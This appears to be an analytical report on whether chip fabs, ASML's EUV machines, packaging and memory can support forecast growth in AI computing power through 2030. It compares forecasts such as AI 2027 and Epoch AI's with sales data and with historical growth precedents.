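The construction times are well established, but it is less certain that chipmakers would wait to see what one round of fabs earns before ordering equipment for the next. In 2026 they were already ordering lithography machines for 2028, and some wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, long before they could know what the 2027 fabs would earn. Epoch AI concedes that a big enough push could make some of the steps overlap.

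### Dylan Patel's EUV ceiling

Companies can build more clean rooms given enough time, but ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to fill them. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel argued in March 2026 that these machines would become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029.

Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells data on fabs, chips and data centres. When his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how much capacity Google would have by the end of the next year, he answered "Buy my data." SemiAnalysis benefits when people expect a supply shortage soon, but it also needs its forecasts to be right. Outsiders can check the implications of his inputs, though not most of the inputs themselves.

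He starts with the wafers needed to fill one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips: about 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, so the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million. He puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million. If a 5 nm wafer takes 15 passes, that leaves just under five for each DRAM wafer, and memory accounts for about 40% of the total.

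He estimates that an EUV tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours, or about 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes would therefore require 3.4 tools, which he rounds to 3.5.

To estimate the number of EUV machines, he adds ASML's expected deliveries to the 250–300 that chipmakers already had. ASML would deliver 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising gradually to 100 in 2030. These deliveries add up to about 430 machines and would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per GW of annual chip production, that is enough for 200 GW of new AI chips a year if every EUV machine in the world were used for AI.

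The arithmetic is right, but the fleet could reach a rate of 200 GW a year only after 2030. ASML takes each machine apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing it at the fab takes many months, so machines delivered late in 2030 would make few chips that year.

The figure of 75 wafers an hour is the most questionable input, since ASML rates its current machine at about 220–230. *Terafab*, by the blogger fernandovd, who worked on EUV at ASML, assumes 220 wafers an hour and 85% uptime, or 1.64 million passes per tool each year. It also estimates only about 0.7 million passes per gigawatt, based on Blackwell chips and far fewer logic wafers. Together these numbers imply 0.43 tools per gigawatt, an eighth of Patel's figure, so 700 tools would support about 1,600 GW a year.

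Production in 2025 suggests that Patel's throughput is much closer to the truth than fernandovd's. By fernandovd's count, chipmakers had about 330 EUV tools in volume production at the end of 2025. At fernandovd's throughput, those tools could have made 540 million passes a year. The world's 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025 needed at most about 76 million passes, at 20 per wafer. Memory, older processes and development work also use EUV, but they are unlikely to use six times as much as leading-edge logic. At Patel's throughput, the same tools could make 195 million passes a year, which leaves a plausible amount for the other uses. The rated throughput assumes a standard dose of light, and fabs probably often use more, which slows the machine.

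The table gives gigawatts of AI chips a year. It keeps Patel's figures of 700 tools, 90% uptime and 2 million passes per gigawatt, and varies the other two inputs.

| Wafers per hour | All EUV capacity for AI | 80% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 207 | 166 | 103 | 62 |
| 100 | 276 | 221 | 138 | 83 |
| 150 | 414 | 331 | 207 | 124 |
| 220 | 607 | 486 | 304 | 182 |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year, which is a quarter of the table's top-left figure. Every figure in the table is high enough to allow the average of 54 GW a year that the AI Futures Project's revised forecast requires from the whole industry. At the 30% share that Enverus assumes, Patel's method gives a limit of 62 GW, well above Enverus's range of 18–35 GW for 2030, so Enverus may expect something else to hold production back.

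Fabs would probably be a tighter limit than EUV machines. On Patel's numbers, 200 GW a year would take 12.2 million leading-edge logic wafers, more than three times the world's output in 2025. Total leading-edge output would have to grow 1.26x a year to supply that many, even if phones and PCs got none of them. If output grew 1.15x a year instead, fabs would make about 7.6 million wafers in 2030, enough for 125 GW with nothing left for other products. Adding 200 GW a year would also take 34 million DRAM wafers, about twice TSMC's total wafer capacity in 2024.

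### What ASML plans to build

ASML raised its plans soon after Patel made his estimate. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, would add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Patel had expected even very aggressive expansion to bring ASML to only a little over 100 machines by the end of the decade, a level ASML now hopes to reach two years sooner.

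In October, ASML said that even this would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028.

The higher plan would raise the ceiling only modestly. If ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 and stays at that level, it will deliver 480 from 2026 to 2030, about 50 more than on Patel's schedule, and the ceiling will rise from 200 GW to about 215 GW. If output instead grew 30% a year through 2030, ASML would deliver about 590 and the ceiling would be near 245 GW. Most of the additional machines would arrive too late to make many chips by 2030.

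Sources disagree about what stops ASML from building machines faster. Fernandovd blames its suppliers, especially Zeiss, where a small group of specialists finishes the mirrors by hand. Patel also emphasises the mirrors, of which each machine needs about 18. But Sterling, in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, writes that JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's chief financial officer in September reported that the limit was assembly speed, not the supply chain.

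If that's right, ASML has an easier way to expand. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is cutting the time each machine spends in its clean rooms from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. ASML could then build about 40% more machines a year in the same floor space. A second campus won't add capacity until its first phase opens in 2029, according to Jacob (2026), *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*.

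ASML has fallen short of an expansion plan before. In 2022, it planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025–2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*, but it has reached only about 65. This is probably because chipmakers cut back after 2022, so ASML didn't need the extra capacity. Customers now want more machines than ASML can build, so weak demand is a much smaller risk to the new plan, at least through 2028.

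### The case for a slowdown around 2028

AI-related chips probably take about a third of leading-edge wafers already, and at recent growth rates they would take most of them during 2028. The fabs that TSMC decided to build after recognising the shortage will mostly reach full output later than that. From 2028 until they do, AI's wafer use can't grow much faster than total capacity, so growth in AI compute output would slow. If capacity grows 1.15x to 1.26x a year and chips improve 1.35x a year, that output would grow about 1.55x to 1.7x a year.

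Patel puts the turning point even earlier, claiming that AI chips can't take any more capacity from phones and PCs. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast from his own firm, SemiAnalysis, that AI's share of 3 nm output will rise from under 60% to 86% in a single year. Some of those wafers become available because phones move to 2 nm, but SemiAnalysis also expects weak phone sales to free up others.

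The slowdown could come later or be milder if fabs process more wafers on each EUV machine. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one, and fernandovd cites a longer-term goal of about 330 by 2030. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that fabs already own. Channel NewsAsia's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML is relying on the new model and the upgrades to add capacity before its new campus opens. Patel left these improvements out for simplicity, so his 200 GW ceiling is too low in this respect. If the whole fleet became 50% faster, the ceiling would rise to about 300 GW.

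But Sterling reports that EUV use per chip is also rising, and fernandovd expects Intel's coming 14A process to have 20–25 EUV layers, compared with about 15 for the process used to make Blackwell. If the 20 EUV passes at 3 nm became 25, fabs would need 25% faster machines just to make the same number of logic wafers. Faster machines also don't add clean-room space, though they fit more capacity into the existing space.

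Better chip design is a stronger reply because it needs no new fabs. Patel says that Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, Hopper, when running two large Chinese models at 100 tokens a second, although Nvidia makes both on nearly the same process. Most of that gain comes from how the chips connect to one another and move data, which H100e doesn't measure. Useful computing power could therefore keep growing quickly after growth in H100e slows. A forecast in H100e can't rely on this, though, because it already assumes that performance per unit of area keeps growing 1.35x a year. Design would have to improve faster than before to make up for fewer wafers.

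Dwarkesh Patel suggested going back to 7 nm fabs, which can work without EUV, and guessed that they might add 50 or 100 GW. That is too high for the 150,000 wafers a month he had in mind. A year's output would support about 30 GW, even if a 7 nm wafer supported as much capacity as a 3 nm one. Dylan Patel says a model spread over more of these weaker chips loses speed every time data passes between them, though he thinks companies might still use them if they were desperate enough for computing power.

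More suppliers would help with clean rooms but not with EUV machines, because Samsung, Intel and Terafab also have to buy from ASML and would take machines that TSMC could have used. According to Lapedus, an analyst at TD Cowen expects TSMC to get 38 of ASML's 88 machines in 2027, fewer than the roughly 45 it would like. Observer reports that Terafab doesn't plan to make even a test chip before May or June 2027. New suppliers could help substantially around 2030 if their processes work, but they are unlikely to prevent a shortage in 2028.

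## Chip output since 2022 compared with the forecasts

Chip sales data run to the middle of 2026, which is enough to check the early years of each forecast, but not yet whether production will slow around 2028.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Most of these checks rely on Epoch AI's sales estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the revenue from each chip model by the model's average price. To estimate that revenue, it takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing, subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services, and uses executives' comments to split the rest between models. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, or roughly 300,000 GPUs at about $37,000 each.

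Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments to Broadcom and divides them by a price per chip based on the cost of the parts and Broadcom's margin. The Amazon estimates depend mainly on one disclosure by the company, and the Huawei estimates depend mainly on outside analysts.

Huang's statement about sales through October 2025 is a check on Epoch AI's model. The model's estimate is about 460,000 below his count of Blackwells and 300,000 above his count of 4 million H100s and H200s. These errors largely cancel in the number of GPUs, but a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the model would be nearly 0.9 million H100e too low, or about 5% of the world's stock. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI has adjusted the model in response to Nvidia's disclosures. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI raised its assumed prices after a bug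 fix pushed the model's estimate of H100 sales above what Nvidia had disclosed.

Estimates for other companies have changed much more. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, mostly because it now thought Google had switched to newer models sooner. In March, it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The first change added roughly 0.8 million H100e to the world total and the second removed about 0.7 million, so the total hardly changed.

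### From 3.3x to 2.5x a year

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. It described this as growth in total capacity but fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter. Its October figure of 2.5x is also for quarterly sales, and is lower mainly because it excludes the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, when the first ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100.

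The January data already showed the slower growth rate. Quarterly sales rose from 0.92 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6x a year.

The 3.3x figure is not very precise. Epoch AI had only part of the sales for the last quarter of 2025, and a fit that leaves out the incomplete first and last quarters gives about 3.9x. It also had no data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024. These companies account for 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024 in Epoch AI's table, though it judged that the missing data hardly mattered because they made less than 10% of chips at that time. Without them, the same fit gives about 3.5x.

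Epoch AI saw some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The data cover only about ten quarters, and sales of computing power rise in steps as buyers move to new chips. In the January table, sales rose 43% in the first quarter of 2025, when Blackwell was replacing Hopper, then 12% in the second quarter and 28% in the third. Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin but had not recorded any revenue from it by July 2026, so the latest quarters may be a lull between chip generations.

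Growth of 2.5x a year is slightly above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 2.3x a year for the total computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019.

The case for a slowdown is stronger for capacity to run AI agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's index, explains that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the accumulated stock grew 4.6x. The stock can't keep growing at a faster rate than the additions to it for long. Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the H200's capacity per GPU, but Epoch AI expects the next chip, Rubin, to have only 2.2 times the GB300's. These capacities are theoretical, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 reached about half its calculated speed.

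### More silicon and better chips

Nvidia's sales show how much of the growth came from factories. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. For the last quarter of 2025, it converts Epoch AI's estimate of spending on each type of chip into a number of chips.

| Nvidia's AI chips | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs sold | 1.3M | 3.8M | 4.5M | 3.0x | 1.2x |
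| Large dies in them | 1.3M | 4.0M | 7.7M | 3.1x | 1.9x |
| Computing power (H100e) | 1.1M | 3.3M | 8.9M | 3.0x | 2.7x |

Nvidia sold three times as many GPUs in 2024 as in 2023, and they were of much the same kind. In 2025 it sold only 1.2 times as many as in 2024, but most of them had two dies instead of one, so the number of dies nearly doubled. The number of dies is a good measure of the silicon TSMC had to supply, because a Blackwell die is about the same size as an H100 die.

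Computing power per die rose 1.4x in 2025, but this overstates the technical improvement. A Blackwell die performs only about 1.26 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 die. Most of the remaining gain came from Nvidia selling fewer H20s, a chip for China that counts as 0.15 H100e because Nvidia reduced its performance to comply with US export rules.

Better chips seem to matter much more when the measure is performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, barely improving until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year. Spending on chips grew more slowly in 2025, rising about 1.6x to $196 billion.

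But part of the improvement in performance per dollar comes from a lower price per die. An H100 has one die and cost about $28,000 in 2024, while a GB200 has two and costs about $37,000 per GPU, or about a third less per die. The performance measure Epoch AI uses here also puts a GB300 at almost 4 H100s, compared with 2.5 in its sales data, probably because the measure counts faster 4-bit arithmetic. The rise in performance per dollar is therefore a poor guide to how much less silicon future chips will need.

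### Wafers, packaging and memory

The AI boom barely shows in world silicon shipments. They rose only about 5–6% in 2025, to around 13 billion square inches, according to SEMI. Logic wafers for the accelerators of the four largest designers made up about 0.3% of that area, so doubling the number of these wafers would barely change the total.

Figures TSMC presented at a 2026 symposium show much faster growth. The Standard gives the total growth for accelerator wafers and the yearly rates for the other two rows below. The remaining growth figures are calculated from those.

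| TSMC's figure | Period | Growth per year | Total growth | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI accelerator wafers | 2022–2026 | 1.8x | 11-fold | 2026 is a forecast |
| CoWoS capacity | 2022–2027 | more than 1.8x | more than 19-fold | 2026 and 2027 are plans |
| 2 nm and A16 capacity | 2026–2028 | 1.7x | 2.9-fold | All planned |

The first row shows demand, which may include orders that TSMC can't fill. The growth it shows seems low compared with Epoch AI's data, in which the number of Nvidia dies grew about ninefold between 2022 and 2025 alone. TSMC may be counting a wider range of chips, which would make its 2022 starting point larger.

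The Taipei Times reports 90% annual growth in CoWoS capacity instead of "more than 80%". Over five years, 90% annual growth would multiply capacity by about 25, compared with about 19 at 80%.

The 70% growth rate for 2 nm and its successor A16 is a poor guide to how fast TSMC as a whole can grow, because a new process starts from almost nothing. In 2026 TSMC was still increasing 2 nm production at five factories. Phone makers are also moving to 2 nm, so much of that capacity won't go to AI.

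Growth in packaging capacity has been slowing. Epoch AI collects analysts' estimates of CoWoS capacity. The midpoints of these estimates are 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024, 70,000 at the end of 2025 and an expected 100,000 at the end of 2026. That is growth of 2.6x, then 1.9x, then about 1.4x. The number of accelerators may grow more slowly than wafer capacity, because larger packages take up more of each wafer. TSMC's newest packages hold 12 HBM stacks, whereas a B200 has 8.

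The most reliable figures for memory are in dollars. The HBM market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, or 1.9x. Much of that growth had happened by the end of 2024, and sales in the last quarter of 2025 were only 1.5x those in the same quarter of 2024. Since prices per gigabyte vary between generations of HBM, the volume of memory may have grown at a different rate.

### How the forecasts did

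*AI 2027* forecast 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a count of more than 15 million. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports 17.1 million from Stanford University's AI Index, which appears to use the same data. Epoch AI's January table adds up to 18.1 million.

That table leaves out most of Nvidia's and Google's sales in the last quarter of 2025. Including them, and using the lower Trainium2 count, gives about 20 million H100e. The table has just under 7 million at the end of 2024, so this total fits Epoch AI's later statement that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Dean's forecast was therefore about 10% too low, which is well within the uncertainty of the data.

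Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the stock of AI chips at 32–33 million H100e in mid-2026, after growth of 2.6x in a year. Dean's forecast implied about 27 million by then, assuming a constant growth rate. He forecast 40 million for the end of 2026, so the industry needed to sell only 7 or 8 million more in six months. Google's TPUs from Broadcom added 2 million in the third quarter alone, and Nvidia had sold about 3 million in the last quarter of 2025. The stock will almost certainly pass 40 million before the end of 2026.

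One published figure seems to contradict this. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch AI for "about 20 million AI chips" in data centres in the summer of 2026, without specifying H100e or physical chips. Either way, the number matches the total at the end of 2025, the last quarter for which Epoch AI had complete estimates, so it was probably out of date.

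The table compares these and other forecasts with the data.

| Forecast | What it measures | Forecast value | Estimate from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Installed stock, end of 2025 | 18M H100e | about 20M |
| *AI 2027* | Installed stock, end of 2026 | 40M H100e | 32–33M by mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Growth in CoWoS capacity, 2025 and 2026 | 2x a year | 1.9x, then about 1.4x expected |
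| Epoch AI, 2024 | Growth in accelerator dies to 2030 | 1.3–2x a year | 1.9x in 2025 (Nvidia) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Growth in leading-edge wafers | 1.05–1.2x a year | about 1.5x in 2025 |
| *Situational Awareness* | Computing power made in 2024 | 5–10M H100e | about 5M |
| *GATE* | Growth of the stock in 2025 | about 2x | about 3x |

Dean's total was close because two errors roughly cancelled out. First, he overestimated the growth of packaging. He expected TSMC to beat its plan of 1.6x a year through 2026 and double its capacity each year, to about 150,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If the expected 100,000 is right, TSMC will have grown 1.6x a year from the end of 2024, as planned. Second, he reduced his growth rate too much to allow for harder packaging. TSMC told the Taipei Times that 98% of its CoWoS packages now work, so losses there can't be large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*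 confirms his prediction that packaging and memory would be the constraint in 2025.

Growth in dies was near the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range. Wafers for all four large designers grew about 2.2x in 2025, slightly above the range. The range is for average growth until 2030, so one year above it doesn't refute the projection. One year of doubling followed by five years of 1.2x growth would average 1.3x a year, the bottom of the range.

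Epoch AI's 2024 range for leading-edge wafers and Dean's 15% estimate were both clearly too low for 2025. But both were estimates of how fast TSMC would build capacity, and output could grow faster than capacity for a while because TSMC had idle lines in 2023 that it could bring back into use. Epoch AI's wafer count may also be somewhat high, since its 2025 count for 3 nm wafers is about 8% above SemiAnalysis's.

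The result for *GATE* is further evidence that the model penalizes rapid growth too harshly. It assumes $200 billion of hardware spending in 2025, almost exactly what buyers spent on chips, but they got much more computing power for that money than the model predicts. Davidson's 2023 assumption that chip supply would grow fivefold between 2022 and 2030 also looks far too low for accelerators, given the ninefold growth in the number of Nvidia dies by 2025. His figure of 1.25x a year is harder to score because he excluded growth from displacing other chips.

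### What the first years show about 2030

Forecasts that differ widely for 2030 can look almost the same after two years. If one forecast has the number of dies growing 1.6x a year and another 2x, the second gives only 1.6 times as many dies after two years, but 3.8 times as many after six. Epoch AI's sales estimates are precise enough to rule out very slow growth since 2022, but their intervals are still too wide to distinguish the middle of its 2024 range from the top.

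Dean also had an easier task forecasting 2025 and 2026 than later years. When he published his forecast in April 2025, TSMC had announced its packaging plans, memory makers had sold nearly all their HBM for 2025, and the fabs that would make the chips already existed. His accuracy is good evidence that suppliers carried out their plans and buyers kept paying, but much weaker evidence about factories nobody had begun to build.

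Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 looks more likely than it did. To reach it, the stock has to grow about 2.1x a year from its mid-2026 level, which is slower than it has been growing. The fabs for those chips already exist or are nearly finished.

The record so far is a poor test of the forecasts for 2030 because chip companies achieved much of the growth in ways they can't repeat for long. TSMC filled idle lines, AI designers took wafers that other products would have used, and memory makers converted DRAM lines to HBM. Later growth depends more on new fabs and on ASML's EUV machines, which Patel expects to be the main constraint by 2030. Sales through mid-2026 are almost no guide to how quickly the supply of fabs and machines can expand. The number of EUV machines ASML delivers in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence, as will whether TSMC's new 3 nm fabs reach full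 production on time.

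## Which assumptions exceed every precedent

For years without sales data yet, the best check on the forecasts is whether any industry has ever grown as fast as they require. Most of the assumed growth rates have a precedent. The exceptions mainly involve one product growing very fast for many years, or a whole economy growing as fast as a single company once did.

### The matching rule

A historical case has to match a forecast in four ways to count as a precedent:

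- Level: growth in the world's fabs needs a precedent from the whole industry, since one company, process generation or product can grow much faster.
- Quantity: wafers match wafers, and computing power matches DRAM bits or transistors.
- Duration: the historical run has to be at least two-thirds as long as the forecast, unless a shorter run produced more growth in total.
- Starting size: growth from almost nothing doesn't count.

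Nvidia's sales grew much faster in 2023 when measured in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI cites reported shipments of 3.76 million data-centre GPUs, up from 2.64 million in 2022, a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's later sales table covers only the A100, the H100 and their Chinese versions, and implies unit growth of about 1.5x after allowing for a missing month in early 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), those sales grew nearly fourfold, because H100s were replacing the much slower A100s.

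There is no long series of wafer counts for a single type of chip, so the closest match for accelerator dies is the number of DRAM chips. The number of Ford cars is a looser match and appears in the table only where it would change the result.

A forecast is "within" the record if a matching case grew clearly faster. It is "at the edge" if its yearly growth factor is within about a tenth of the fastest match, and "beyond" if it is higher than that. The last column covers growth since 2023 separately because some forecasters extrapolated from the AI boom, so that growth can't independently support their forecasts.

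| Assumption | Growth per year | Closest match before 2023 | Class | Compared with the AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: leading-edge wafers to 2030 | 1.05–1.20x | Semiconductor Digest: foundries' newest processes, 1.7x for 3 years | Within | Slower than 2025 (1.5x) |
| Epoch AI: all TSMC wafers if spending grows 50% a year | 1.27x | TSMC: 1.08x for 9 years | Beyond; within if TSMC's first 8 years count (1.9x) | Beyond (about 1.05x in 2024) |
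| Epoch AI: accelerator dies to 2030, low end | 1.3x | Hutcheson: DRAM chips, 1.50x for 9 years | Within | Slower |
| Epoch AI: accelerator dies, middle | 1.6x | Hutcheson: DRAM chips, 1.56x for 5 years | At the edge | Slower |
| Epoch AI: accelerator dies, high end | 2x | Hutcheson: DRAM chips, 1.56x for 5 years | Beyond; at the edge if Ford counts (2.0x for 4 years) | Nvidia matched the rate for only 3 years |
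| *AI 2027*: packaging capacity, 2025–27 | 2x | Semiconductor Digest: foundries' newest processes, 1.7x for 3 years | Beyond; at the edge if Ford counts | At the edge (1.9x a year, 2023–26) |
| *AI 2027*: HBM production, 2025–27 | 2x | Hutcheson: DRAM bits, 2.26x for 9 years | Within for bits; beyond for memory chips (1.56x) | At the edge (revenue grew 1.9x in 2025) |
| *AI 2027*: total computing power to 2027 | 2.25x | Hutcheson: DRAM bits, 2.26x for 9 years | At the edge; beyond for transistors (1.72x) | Slower |
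| *AI 2027*: chip production after 2027 | 1.25x | Hutcheson: DRAM chips, 1.50x for 9 years | Within | Slower |
| *Situational Awareness*: wafers for AI, 2024–30 | 1.9x | Hutcheson: DRAM chips, 1.56x for 5 years | Beyond; at the edge if Ford counts | Nvidia matched the rate for only 3 years |
| *Situational Awareness*: all leading-edge wafers, 2028–30 | 1.6x | Semiconductor Digest: foundries' newest processes, 1.7x for 3 years | At the edge; beyond on starting size | Slightly faster than 2025 (1.5x) |
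| ASML's plan for EUV tools, 2026–28 | 1.3x | *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd*: TSMC, 1.34x for 2 years | At the edge | No run long enough yet |
| Davidson: number of chips | 1.25x | Hutcheson: DRAM chips, 1.50x for 9 years | Within; at the edge for world silicon area (1.24x) | Slower |
| Davidson: computing output in the long run | about 3x | Hutcheson: DRAM bits, 2.26x for 9 years | Beyond | Beyond (2.5x since 2024) |
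| *GATE*: computing power in the first year, default settings | 2.0x | Hutcheson: DRAM bits, 2.26x for 9 years | Within | Slower than 2025 (about 3x) |
| *GATE*: computing power if a tenth of world output buys hardware | 5x in one year | Hutcheson: DRAM bits, 3.5x in one year | Beyond | Beyond |
| AI-run industry: yearly doubling | 2x | Epoch AI: solar capacity, 1.5x for 9 years | Beyond; at the edge if Ford counts | Beyond for a whole economy |
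| AI-run industry: weekly doubling | about 10¹⁵-fold | None | Beyond | Beyond |

*AI 2027* uses the same growth rates for packaging and HBM that Dean used before he divided by 1.2 to account for harder manufacturing. His adjusted rate for finished chips, 1.65x, is at the edge of the historical record, as is the middle of Epoch AI's range.

The precedent for EUV machines is weak, because lithography machines are very different from wafers, and ASML has already missed one expansion plan when demand fell short. Dylan Patel's slower path, from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030, requires only 1.09x growth a year.

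### Where the match decides the result

DRAM bits are a better comparison than transistors for *AI 2027*'s total computing power, because accelerators are gaining share of the chip industry, as DRAM once did. The transistor count covers the whole industry, so its growth doesn't include gains in share. Dean's 2.25x is therefore at the edge of the record. The comparison would become less favourable to the forecast if accelerators came to dominate chipmaking, because they would have little share left to gain.

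HBM is harder to classify because Dean doesn't specify what doubles. Doubling the number of bits each year has a long precedent in ordinary DRAM, where each new generation of chips stored much more than the last. Doubling the number of chips each year would require far more wafers and machines, and the fastest sustained growth in the number of DRAM chips was much slower.

Starting size matters most for the last two years of Aschenbrenner's path, 2028 to 2030. Foundries expanded their newest processes 1.7x a year from 2000 to 2003, but that added only about 2.4 million wafers of yearly capacity each year, and some of those wafers were probably smaller. Aschenbrenner's path requires adding 4.5 million a year, starting from 5.8 million, which is about three times what the foundries started with in 2000.

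The same expansion looks more ordinary as part of one company's total capacity. If TSMC built all of it and kept its older capacity unchanged, its total capacity would rise from about 20 million wafers in 2028 to 29 million in 2030, or 1.2x a year. That is slower than TSMC grew in the mid-1990s, but much faster than its growth of 1.08x a year since becoming large.

Epoch AI's conditional growth rate of 27% a year would multiply TSMC's capacity by 4.2 from 2024 to 2030. TSMC has grown faster in single years, such as 2010, but here too, the only six-year precedents are from when the company was small.

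### New causes and old demand

A forecast that exceeds every historical precedent may be right if something has changed since those cases. Strong demand alone isn't such a change, because most of those cases had it too. In 2021, customers wanted far more chips than they could get, yet world capacity grew only 8.5%, according to IC Insights.

Epoch AI's 27% relies entirely on demand, since nothing in the calculation makes a fab quicker to build or easier to equip than before.

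The *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness* also argues mostly from demand, inferring from AI revenue that companies will pay for the fabs. On supply, Aschenbrenner describes packaging and memory as comparatively "easy" to scale. He points out that TSMC was building entirely new plants for CoWoS and that Nvidia was starting to find other packaging methods to get around the shortage.

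Epoch AI was more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner about packaging growth, because a packaging plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many vendors. So far Aschenbrenner seems closer to the truth. CoWoS capacity grew 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025. Before 2023, wafer capacity on new processes never grew that fast for that long.

Packaging lines are quicker and cheaper to add than fabs, which distinguishes them from the historical cases in the table. This supports the 2x growth in *AI 2027* better than Dean's argument, which is mostly that capacity had grown 2.5x the year before. Even so, growth is expected to slow to about 1.4x in 2026, and fast growth in packaging is not evidence that fabs can grow as fast.

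US export controls on HBM sales to China left more of the industry's output for US chip designers in 2025 without any new factories, a gain that can't be repeated. According to Epoch AI, China was a major buyer until the controls closed off that market, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024. That is enough for 875,000 B200s at eight stacks each, although the price of about $200 a stack suggests that these were an older type.

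In a more lasting change, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for the EUV machines in them. Unlike ordinary buyers, these customers would bear much of the risk of overbuilding. The US government set a precedent when it paid for aircraft factories during the Second World War, when aircraft output doubled every year for four years. If memory makers accept many such offers, the wartime record becomes a fairer comparison for HBM than the cautious expansions of the 2010s.

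The main supply-side argument for accelerator dies growing 2x a year, and for Aschenbrenner's 1.9x growth in AI wafers, is that AI chips can take wafers from phones and PCs. They can, but DRAM also gained share while it was growing fastest, and new processes received nearly all of the industry's new capacity. The historical rates already include these gains, so taking share can't explain why accelerators should grow faster for longer.

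Davidson's long-run 3x comes mostly from better chips. He assumes that if the industry's research spending grew 17% a year, performance per dollar would eventually improve 2.4x a year. This extrapolates the past relationship between spending and performance far beyond the observed range. AI researchers could be a new cause of faster improvement, though he bases the 17% on human institutions.

The fivefold growth in *GATE* has no specific cause beyond its planner paying more. *GATE* sets only one absolute limit on computing power, based on the heat that chips give off. It assumes that computers can use at most 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth, which allows 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, or 20 billion times the default starting stock.

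In accounts of AI-run industry, AI and robots would replace the skilled workers whom past manufacturers had to find and train. This has no historical precedent, and it makes yearly doubling a serious possibility even though no economy has come close to it. Weekly doubling would also require nanotechnology that nobody has built. Neither scenario applies to the years before AGI, which *AI 2027*'s chip forecast and Aschenbrenner's path depend on.

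### Doubling accelerator dies every year to 2030

AI companies may come to want growth near the high end of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI argues that the leading companies may capture a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, and that world production would then have to speed up for them to keep scaling at the same pace. At the high end, with the number of dies doubling each year and each die improving 1.35x, computing output would grow 2.7x a year, slightly faster than the recent 2.5x.

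The calculation starts from 2025, when the four largest designers used about 380,000 leading-edge wafers. Five doublings make 32 times as many dies in 2030. The table assumes that:

- dies stay the same size and yields don't change;
- the world's supply of leading-edge wafers grows 1.15x a year from 3.8 million;
- packaging needs grow in proportion to dies, from an average CoWoS capacity of about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025;
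- each logic wafer needs 2.8 DRAM wafers, the ratio in Patel's figures for Rubin.

| Year | Dies (2025 = 1) | Logic wafers needed | Share of leading-edge supply | CoWoS wafers needed per month | DRAM wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 0.38M | 10% | 54,000 | 1.1M |
| 2026 | 2 | 0.76M | 17% | 108,000 | 2.1M |
| 2027 | 4 | 1.5M | 30% | 215,000 | 4.2M |
| 2028 | 8 | 3.0M | 53% | 430,000 | 8.5M |
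| 2029 | 16 | 6.1M | 91% | 860,000 | 17M |
| 2030 | 32 | 12.2M | 159% | 1.7M | 34M |

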